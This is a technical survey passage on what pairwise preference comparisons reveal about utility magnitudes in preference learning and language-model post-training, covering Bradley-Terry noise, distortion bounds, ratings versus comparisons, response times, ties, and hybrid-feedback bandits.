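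Decisions that involve costs require more information, because costs have their own scale, such as money. If C's log-odds against B are 2, C's utility exceeds B's by 2s, so replacing B with C at a cost of 3 is worthwhile if s = 2 but not if s = 1. Deciding whether to play any arm at all also requires the level of the utilities.

Comparisons can settle this last decision if the judge is allowed to choose neither option. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) study a common practice in which a language model writes several responses and a program returns the one with the highest estimated utility, even if all of them are bad. They let people reject all the responses, and treat rejection as an extra arm with a utility of zero. The utility of a response is then its log-odds of being chosen over rejection, and a positive value means that the response is good enough. In a test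 with movie reviews, a program that could hold back poor responses returned 70% fewer unacceptable ones. The zero point depends on the alternative people had in mind when they rejected a response. If the cost changes, people have to answer again, or the learner has to know the unit of the utility scale.

### Two contexts and one budget

Suppose a developer can afford to improve a chatbot's answers to either medical questions or spelling questions, which are equally common. In both contexts, people always prefer the new answer to the old one. Here are two possible assignments of utility:

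| | Gain from the new medical answer | Gain from the new spelling answer | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 5 | 1 | Medical |
| Second assignment | 1 | 5 | Spelling |

Every comparison has the same result under both assignments. A developer who chooses medical questions gains 5 under the first but 1 under the second. Tossing a coin gives an expected gain of 3 under either, and no rule based on these comparisons can guarantee a higher one.

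Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the language model that the developer most prefers among the feasible ones. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Suppose two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, even though one developer prefers the other model. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model gives the better response to two of three prompts, with a gain of 0.2 each time, while the other corrects a medical error on the third, for a gain of 100.

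The problem arises only because a developer can't have both improvements. If a model with the better response to each prompt were feasible, both developers would want it, and the order of the responses would be enough to find it. Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a training run on preference data. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

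The developer can resolve such trade-offs without knowing the full utilities. Whitfill and Slocum show that preferences between models stay the same if we add a separate constant to the utilities for each prompt, or multiply all the utilities by one positive number. Adding 10 to the utility of every medical answer therefore doesn't affect the decision, but doubling only those utilities can, because the two contexts would no longer be measured in the same unit.

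The same reasoning applies to two people instead of two contexts if the goal is the highest average utility. Other goals require different information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Nash welfare can be compared without a common unit, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product. But the comparison depends on each person's zero point, which doesn't matter when comparing averages.

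### How much utility an order can lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how large the loss can be. In post-training, developers adjust a language model already trained on a large body of text. In their theoretical model, the language model has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and post-training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompts. The language model sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and uses the same strategy, or the same random mixture of strategies, for all prompts in a category.

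Zhao and colleagues assume ideal comparison data. For any prompt and any two strategies, a labeler always correctly identifies the response with the higher utility, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. There is only one utility function, so people don't disagree.

Their first example has three prompts in one category. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
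|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The careful strategy has the highest total utility, but it comes second on every prompt. The direct strategy wins more comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first. Other methods have the same problem, because the comparisons would not change if the careful strategy were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, but the direct strategy would then be the best.

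Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any learning algorithm. If there are m strategies, and many more prompts than strategies or categories, then for some utility function the best achievable average utility is at least on the order of sqrt(m) times the algorithm's. This holds even if the utilities on each prompt must sum to 1.

A simple version of the proof has one category and 100 strategies. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 is best for group 1, strategy 2 for group 2 and so on, and the remaining strategies follow in a fixed order. Whatever the algorithm does with these orders, it must give at least one of the first ten strategies a probability of 0.1 or less. Suppose this is strategy 7. Now let strategy 7 be worth almost 1 on the prompts in group 7, where the others are worth almost nothing, and let every strategy be worth about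 0.01 on all other prompts. The average utilities are

always strategy 7: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109
the algorithm: at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019,

so the best average is at least 5.7 times the algorithm's. The choice of strategy matters much only in group 7, but the orders give no sign of this. The result is a worst case and gives no estimate of the typical loss.

A small amount of numerical data would remove most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that if each voter (here, each prompt) supplies a number of utility values proportional to the square of log(m), where m is the number of strategies, the worst-case loss factor stays below a constant for any m.

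They suspect that comparisons penalize strategies that are seldom the best but do fairly well everywhere, such as backtracking, where a language model goes back to check or correct its own steps. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, labeled the pairs and preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. This supports the idea that backtracking loses comparisons when it isn't needed. But since both answers were always correct, the test could not measure how much utility backtracking adds by preventing mistakes.

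### Do noisy comparisons contain the missing magnitudes?

The proof by Whitfill and Slocum and the square-root bound both assume noiseless comparisons. Real judges make errors, and under the Bradley-Terry model the error rate reveals the size of a utility difference. One could therefore object that real comparisons provide the information that noiseless ones lack.

In the two-context example, the objection succeeds if both contexts have the same noise scale. With s = 1 and gains of 5 and 1, the new medical answer wins 99.3% of comparisons and the new spelling answer wins 73.1%. The log-odds are 5 and 1, so the developer correctly improves the medical answers. The developer doesn't need to know s, because a shared noise scale puts both gains in the same unit.

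The objection fails if the noise scales differ. Suppose s is 5 for medical answers, because they are hard to judge, and 0.2 for spelling answers, because mistakes are easy to see. The gains are still 5 and 1, but the log-odds are now 1 and 5. The medical answer wins 73.1% of comparisons and the spelling answer wins 99.3%, so the developer improves spelling even though the medical gain is larger. Collecting more comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

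Whitfill and Slocum object to reading magnitudes from a Bradley-Terry fit for much the same reason that Davidson and Marschak left out pairs in which one option always wins. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice may both win nearly 100% of comparisons, even though the second matters much more. They also note that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, too few to estimate a win probability. This objection is weaker because a reward function with shared features can pool the results of many pairs.

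Zhao and colleagues add that the learner has to know how noise relates to strength of preference, and that even this may not be enough. In their second theorem, strategy i beats strategy j on a prompt with probability u_i/(u_i + u_j), where u is the utility the learner wants to average. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the strengths, not their logarithms, are the utilities. The win probabilities depend only on ratios, so utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt give the same probabilities as 0.009 and 0.001 on another. The learner therefore has no common unit across prompts, even though it knows exactly how utilities determine win probabilities. The worst-case factor rises to order m because the utilities on each prompt no longer have to sum to 1.

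### Asking people for magnitudes

Whitfill and Slocum also asked five labelers directly how much better one response was than another. Across more than 25,000 pairs, the labelers stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse. They reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better one. One pair received a value of 6.34 because the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?". Another received 0.13 because both responses were accurate and one was only more formal and informative.

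Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing the utilities fitted to these amounts selects the most preferred model if a dollar is worth the same in every context and the data cover every pair. In practice, they divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which can remove the common unit. Suppose one labeler judges medical answers and states amounts of 10 and 50, while another judges spelling answers and states 0.1 and 0.5. After the division, both have values of 0.5 and 2.5. The division does little harm if all labelers see a similar mix of prompts.

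They used the data to compare two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model so that the utilities implied by its response probabilities fit people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Their cardinal version, CDPO, uses least squares to fit differences in the implied utilities to the stated amounts.

In the first experiment, two language models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Each method used a labeler's answers on the three prompts to choose between the models. A choice counted as right if it matched the labeler's overall preference or if the labeler liked the models equally. CDPO was right in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. In the other 353 cases, knowing the amounts didn't change the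 choice.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. CDPO received the exact utility differences and DPO only their signs. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. These figures show the value of exact differences, which people can't provide.

The third experiment used the labelers' data to train a full chatbot:

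| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labelers on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement on pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO agrees with the labelers about as often as DPO, but it agrees more often on the pairs they care about and does worse on style. Magnitudes should help with this kind of trade-off. The differences are modest, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. They also depend on the training settings. With a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, CDPO's lead on the weighted measure was 28 percentage points instead of 4.

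The dataset also gives some evidence about the Bradley-Terry model. Training on the amounts gave 56% less squared error in predicting new amounts than training on choices, although it had the advantage of using the same kind of answer it was tested on. The model requires logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair, but it doesn't restrict how utility differences vary from one pair to another. It therefore doesn't require the amounts to follow a logistic distribution across pairs, although Whitfill and Slocum observe that they don't and count this against the model.

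### When the noise is disagreement

An answer may also win 73% of comparisons because 73% of people prefer it. As in the Pell Grant example, the win rate may then reveal little about how much each side cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. Each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and answers one comparison, following a Bradley-Terry model with the same known s for everyone. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the worst case and with unlimited users. When there are many arms, no method can guarantee a distortion below

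(1/(2s)) × (1 + e^(-1/s)) / (1 - e^(-1/s)).

For a method that picks the arm with the highest fitted Bradley-Terry utility, they prove a guarantee equal to the square of this bound:

| Noise scale s | Chance that utility 1 beats utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Guarantee for the Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
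| 0.2 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 25 |

The following population produces the distortion of 5 when s = 0.1. Suppose 4.8% of users have a utility of 1 for a special arm and 0 for all others, while the remaining users have a utility of 0 for the special arm and 0.01 for every other arm. The minority almost always picks the special arm, and each majority user picks the other arm 52.5% of the time, so the special arm wins half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other arms also split evenly, so the data can't be used to identify the special arm. The special arm's average utility is 0.048, compared with 0.0095 for each of the others.

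The minority can at most pick the special arm every time, however much it cares. The majority's weak preference falls on the steepest part of the logistic curve, where each unit of utility has the most influence. With s = 1, the curve is almost straight between utility differences of -1 and 1, so little is lost. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that only a linear link would let win rates reliably identify the arm with the highest average utility.

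Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It computes a von Neumann winner, the lottery over arms that no arm beats more than half the time. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this restriction, but the distortion of the Bradley-Terry method can then grow exponentially with 1/s. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an arm that the final model can hardly use, so the fitted scores for the other two arms are wrong.

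The loss would disappear if each user made enough independent comparisons to reveal their own utilities. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that when s is known and the same for everyone, each user has to repeat a comparison on the order of log(1/Delta) times for each task, and no method can succeed with fewer. Delta is the smallest gap in average utility between two arms.

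To see why, let p be the probability that a given user picks the first arm. With one comparison per user, the learner can estimate only the average of p across users. With d repeats, it can also estimate the averages of p^2, p^3 and so on up to p^d, because p^k is the chance that the user picks the first arm k times in a row. A weighted sum of these powers can only approximate the utility difference, s log(p/(1 - p)), but the error shrinks exponentially in d. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, each extra repeat reduces this error about fourfold when s = 1, but by only about 1% when s = 0.1. The learner therefore needs far more repeats from more reliable users, whose s is smaller.

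The learner also has to combine the answers carefully. If it estimates each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood, limits the estimates to the possible range and averages them, it can need on the order of 1/Delta^2 repeats, because the limits bias the estimates. For a user who picked the first arm w times out of d, Aiyer and Shao instead use

s × (H_w - H_(d-w)), where H_w = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/w and H_0 = 0.

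On average, this estimate exactly equals the sum of powers that approximates the utility difference. Another of their methods stops after a random number of repeats, and in one set of simulations it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task. Even that many may be hard to collect. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all tasks. Repeating a comparison also adds no information if the user remembers their earlier answer and gives it again.

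Sometimes the developer can avoid the trade-off between people by giving different groups different responses. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half the reverse. Any single response or lottery used for everyone gives an average utility of 0.5. Giving each half its favorite raises the average to 1 and requires only each group's order. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups, again with one comparison per user. As data accumulate, its method matches the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group, and the distortion approaches 1 in groups where nearly everyone has the same favorite and the method can give it to them. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared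 with 1.28 for Nash learning applied to everyone at once.

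## Are people's comparisons better data than their ratings, and what can be added to them?

A learner that sees rewards can turn them into comparisons, but not the reverse. The same argument seems to apply to people. If someone rates two items at 70 and 40, we know which one they prefer and also have the two numbers, so ratings should be at least as informative as comparisons. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about the quantity the data measure. In 2014 Shah and colleagues tested whether the conclusion holds for people.

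### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each worker either to answer every question with a number or to see the questions in pairs and pick the one with the larger answer. They then converted the numerical answers into comparisons. For example, a worker who put one distance at 900 miles and the next at 600 counted as having picked the first.

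| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
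| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks. If workers compared two items by first rating each one in their heads, the two error columns should be about equal. The data-processing inequality covers only comparisons computed from the ratings. A person can see which of two circles is larger without estimating the area of either, so the comparison is a separate measurement and can be more accurate.

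The extra errors must come from inconsistency within each worker's own ratings. A common argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently, but that can't explain these results because each conversion used two ratings by the same worker. Someone who overstates every distance by half, for example, still puts the distances in the right order. Some of the extra errors may come from equal ratings, which counted as half an error and are likely when the answers are small numbers, such as counts of spelling mistakes.

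The times are for the whole task. The comparison version was faster every time, but people seem to have given half as many answers in it, since each comparison covered two items. For city distances, each comparison took about 10 seconds and each rating about 19. For taglines, each comparison took about 50 seconds and each rating about 34.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether the difference between the formats could be due to chance. They used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons converted from ratings, taken from six of the experiments, leaving out the one with circles. Their test repeatedly reassigns the answers to two groups at random and counts how often the groups differ as much as the real ones do. It doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model or any other link. The p-value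 was 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test treats all answers as independent, and each worker gave several, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value implies.

The evidence is also weaker for utilities than for facts. Unlike the other five tasks, the tagline and search-result tasks have no correct answers, so "error" in those rows is the share of answers that disagreed with each other, and some of that disagreement may be real differences in taste. Comparisons had an advantage of only 2 and 5 percentage points in these two tasks.

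Simulations can't settle the question. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained software agents to walk, drive and handle objects, using ratings, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback. Several kinds gave competitive results when the feedback was free of errors. But a program computed all the feedback from the true rewards. To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added noise to those rewards and derived the comparisons from the noisy values. The Mechanical Turk experiments contradict the assumption that people's comparisons arise this way. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find realistic error levels.

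### From single answers to estimates

Converting a rating into a comparison throws away the size of the difference. Raw ratings keep it, so they could give better estimates even if each rating is noisier than a comparison. To test this, Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each format, estimated the items' values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times for three of the tasks. They fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and used the ratings as numbers.

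| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank agreement, comparisons | Rank agreement, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks, but clearly better values only for city distances, where the ratings were little better than guesses. For spelling mistakes, the ratings' advantage of 0.008 is much smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.12 and 0.21. This pattern fits the minimax theorems described earlier, which show that comparisons give more accurate estimates if their noise is low enough. Shah and colleagues therefore advise trying both formats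 on a few questions with known answers before choosing one.

Before measuring the errors, they rescaled the true values and both sets of estimates to run from -1 to 1. This gives the comparisons a level and a unit, as two anchor arms would. It also avoids penalizing raters for putting all their answers too high. The squared errors therefore measure errors in the items' relative positions, not in distances in miles.

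### Response times

A website can record how long a person takes to choose without extra effort from them. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this tendency with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence in favor of arm i over arm j starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the utility difference D = mu_i - mu_j, with random fluctuations. The judge picks i when the evidence reaches a threshold a, and j when it reaches -a, where a is higher for a more cautious judge.

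In this model, i wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(-2aD)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with noise scale s = 1/(2a). The average decision time is a × tanh(aD)/D, or a^2 if the arms are equal. If we score a choice of i as 1 and a choice of j as -1, the average score is tanh(aD), and therefore

average score / average decision time = D/a.

If C nearly always beats A, the average score stays close to 1 however large the gap is. The decision time keeps falling as the gap grows, and at large gaps it halves when the gap doubles.

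We can also work out how much the times add. At the moment of choice the evidence is a or -a, and it equals D times the decision time plus a fluctuation whose variance is the decision time. If a is known, the estimate of D therefore has a variance of about one divided by the total decision time. With a = 1/2, so that s = 1, the numbers are:

| Utility gap | Average decision time | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1, choices only | The same, with times |
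|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 510 | 430 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2,200 | 660 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 15,000 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Decision times add nothing when the arms have equal utility and a great deal when their utilities are far apart. The learner that uses them resembles a reward learner in that it needs the same total decision time, 100 units, in every row.

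*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a similar contrast for utilities built from features. As the utilities grow, the variance of the estimated feature weights grows exponentially if the learner uses only choices, but linearly if it also uses response times. Li and colleagues average repeated answers to the same pair, but large datasets seldom contain repeats. Sawarni and colleagues instead predict each pair's response time from its features, and correct the fit so that small prediction errors hardly affect the estimated utilities. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adjust to a new person from a few example answers using choices alone, and adds response times to help it do so.

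Response times can also help determine the unit of the utilities. Choices alone give 2aD, and the ratio above gives D/a. Their product is 2D^2, so the learner can find the size of D without knowing a, and can tell a cautious judge from one with strong preferences. But this measures D relative to the size of the fluctuations, so if medical answers are harder to judge than spelling because the evidence about them is noisier, the learner will still underestimate the medical gains. The level of the utilities also stays unknown, because the drift depends only on their difference.

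All this requires the drift-diffusion model to be right. The learner must also subtract the time spent reading the options, which Li and colleagues assume is known and the same for every pair. This assumption is more plausible for pictures of snacks than for two long answers from a chatbot. Li and colleagues add that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention wanders.

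Their main experiments start from three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant, simulated further answers from the fit, and gave several algorithms the same total time to find the best arm. The algorithm that used response times made fewer mistakes than its choice-only counterpart on all three datasets, and not knowing the reading time made little difference. Close pairs are the most informative, but a choice-only learner that concentrated on them did worse than one that didn't, because close pairs take longer to answer and the learner has to guess which pairs are close. Since the simulated answers came from the fitted model, the results show how much response times help if the model is true, but don't test whether it is true.

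### Strength of preference

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes less. It needs only a signal that rises with the strength of preference within a group of similar answers, such as those of a single person. The signal can be a fast response, a stated strength or agreement among several people. The method sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and fits utilities to that order. For two comparisons, let d1 be the winner's utility minus the loser's in the stronger one, and d2 the same difference in the weaker one. The fit makes the following product as large as possible, along with those of the other groups:

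e^d1/(e^d1 + e^d2 + 1) × e^d2/(e^d2 + 1).

The first factor is larger when d1 exceeds d2, so it pushes the fit toward a bigger utility difference for the stronger preference. The second factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of the weaker preference. If a group has only one comparison, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

The signal thus gives the order of the utility differences, even for pairs that people compare only once. With many arms, this order nearly determines the ratios of the differences, which are what a learner needs to choose between lotteries. It does not determine the level of the utilities or how much a difference is worth in money.

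In simulations with annotators of different speeds, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Its results on real data depend heavily on the signal. In MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language-model responses, 227 crowdworkers gave four answers per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark:

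- Agreement among the four workers raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry fit. It also matched that fit's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).
- Response times did poorly. The workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which may have blurred the link between time and strength.

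Agreement was the best signal, but it also requires the most answers, because each pair has to be judged several times. It is a coarse win share, so it gives much the same information as repeating the comparison. As in the Pell Grant example, it doesn't show how much each person cares. In principle, stated strength does, if people mean the same thing by "clear". The hypothetical payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected are a finer measure of stated strength.

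### Ties

If judges may call a tie, their answers give some information about small differences. Suppose a judge perceives the difference between two arms with logistic noise of scale s = 1, and calls a tie when the perceived difference is between -0.69 and 0.69. Two equal arms then tie a third of the time. Each answer has Fisher information of 0.296, compared with 0.25 when ties aren't allowed, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 340 comparisons instead of 400.

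The gain is larger for unequal arms. At a gap of 3, the weaker arm wins only 2.4% of comparisons, but another 6.6% are ties, which also suggest that the gap isn't very large. If the learner already knows the judge's threshold from other pairs, it needs about 1,200 comparisons instead of 2,200.

Ties can even supply the unit if the threshold for calling one is set in a known unit. For example, the learner could ask the judge to call a tie unless one option seems worth at least a dollar more than the other. If equal arms then tie a third of the time, a dollar is 0.69 noise scales, so s is about $1.44. Ties still don't supply the level. The calculation also assumes that a tie means "about equally good", but the judge may have called it because the options were hard to compare or because they didn't want to think about them.

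Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, although they note that ties could indicate small differences. Metz and colleagues also leave out pairs with nearly equal rewards when they generate comparisons. Neither set of experiments therefore measures what ties would add.

### Asking for both

A learner that can get both rewards and comparisons doesn't have to choose one kind for all arms. In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, the learner pulls one arm and compares one pair in every round. Total regret is a weighted sum, with weight w on the regret from rewards and 1 - w on the regret from comparisons, measured in win probability. For each arm k below the best, let r_k be its shortfall in mean reward, and let d_k be the best arm's probability of beating it minus one half. If the best arm is also the most useful opponent for every other arm, then for large T the regret must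 be at least of the order of

log(T) × the sum over k of the smaller of w/r_k and (1 - w)/d_k.

Suppose w = 0.5 and there are two poor arms. The first has r = 0.05 and d = 0.2, so ruling it out adds regret of 10 with rewards but 2.5 with comparisons, in multiples of log(T) and ignoring constants. The second has r = 0.2 and d = 0.05, so ruling it out adds 2.5 with rewards and 10 with comparisons. A learner that runs two separate algorithms incurs all four amounts, 25 in total, while one that combines the feedback can use whichever kind adds less regret for each arm, for a total of 5.

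The learner needs a fixed amount of information to rule out an arm, and it can add up what it gets from rewards and from comparisons. It keeps regret lowest by getting all of that information from whichever source adds less regret per unit of information. While the learner explores an arm with one kind of query, it can use the other kind to play the best arm it has found so far.

The paper's algorithm, DecoFusion, matches this bound up to a constant without being given the gaps in advance. In each round it randomly picks which kind of query to explore with. If one kind adds no regret, the algorithm explores only with that kind, and its total regret stays below a constant however long it runs. In one simulation with w = 0.5, its regret was about 41 times lower than that of a simpler method that uses both kinds of feedback to remove arms from a shared list of candidates.

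DecoFusion assumes only that rewards and comparisons rank the arms in the same order. In *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that both depend on the same utilities, which are weighted sums of features. Each kind of query may have its own link and noise. Every answer therefore helps estimate the same weights, and the Fisher information from both kinds adds up. Their algorithm queries either an arm or a pair each round until it can identify the best arm with the required confidence. In simulations with 3 to 13 arms, it needed fewer queries than versions that used only rewards or only comparisons. When the two kinds of query had different prices, a second version shifted toward the cheaper kind and lowered the total cost.

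Zeng and colleagues warn that their guarantees may fail if ratings and comparisons reflect different preferences. The Mechanical Turk results don't show whether this happens. Extra noise in the ratings would be harmless, because the model allows for it. But if people rated formal writing highly and ignored formality when comparing, the pooled estimate would match neither their ratings nor their comparisons.

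Which kind of query is more informative depends on the arms. Zeng and colleagues construct two cases with three arms each. A reward in these cases is either 0 or 1, like a thumbs-up, and the chance of a 1 is the logistic function of the arm's utility. With their scale parameter set to 10, the cases look like this:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 5, 4, 4 | 5, -5, -5 |
| Chance that the best arm's reward is 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
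| Chance that another arm's reward is 1 | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| Chance that the best arm wins a comparison | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| Rewards needed to measure the gap | 39,000 | 60,000 |
| Comparisons needed to measure the gap | 510 | 2.2 million |

The last two rows give the number of queries needed for a standard error of 0.1 when the learner estimates the gap between the best arm and one other without using features. In the first case, almost every reward is a 1, so rewards hardly distinguish the arms, while a direct comparison falls on the steep part of the curve. In the second case, the arms are so far apart that the worse one almost never wins a comparison. Each arm's rewards are also lopsided, but less so, because they depend on the arm's distance from zero rather than from the other arm.

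A handful of comparisons would still be enough to identify the best arm in the second case. The stopping rule of Zeng and colleagues needs many more because it estimates uncertainty from the slope of the link function, which is nearly zero at a gap of 10.
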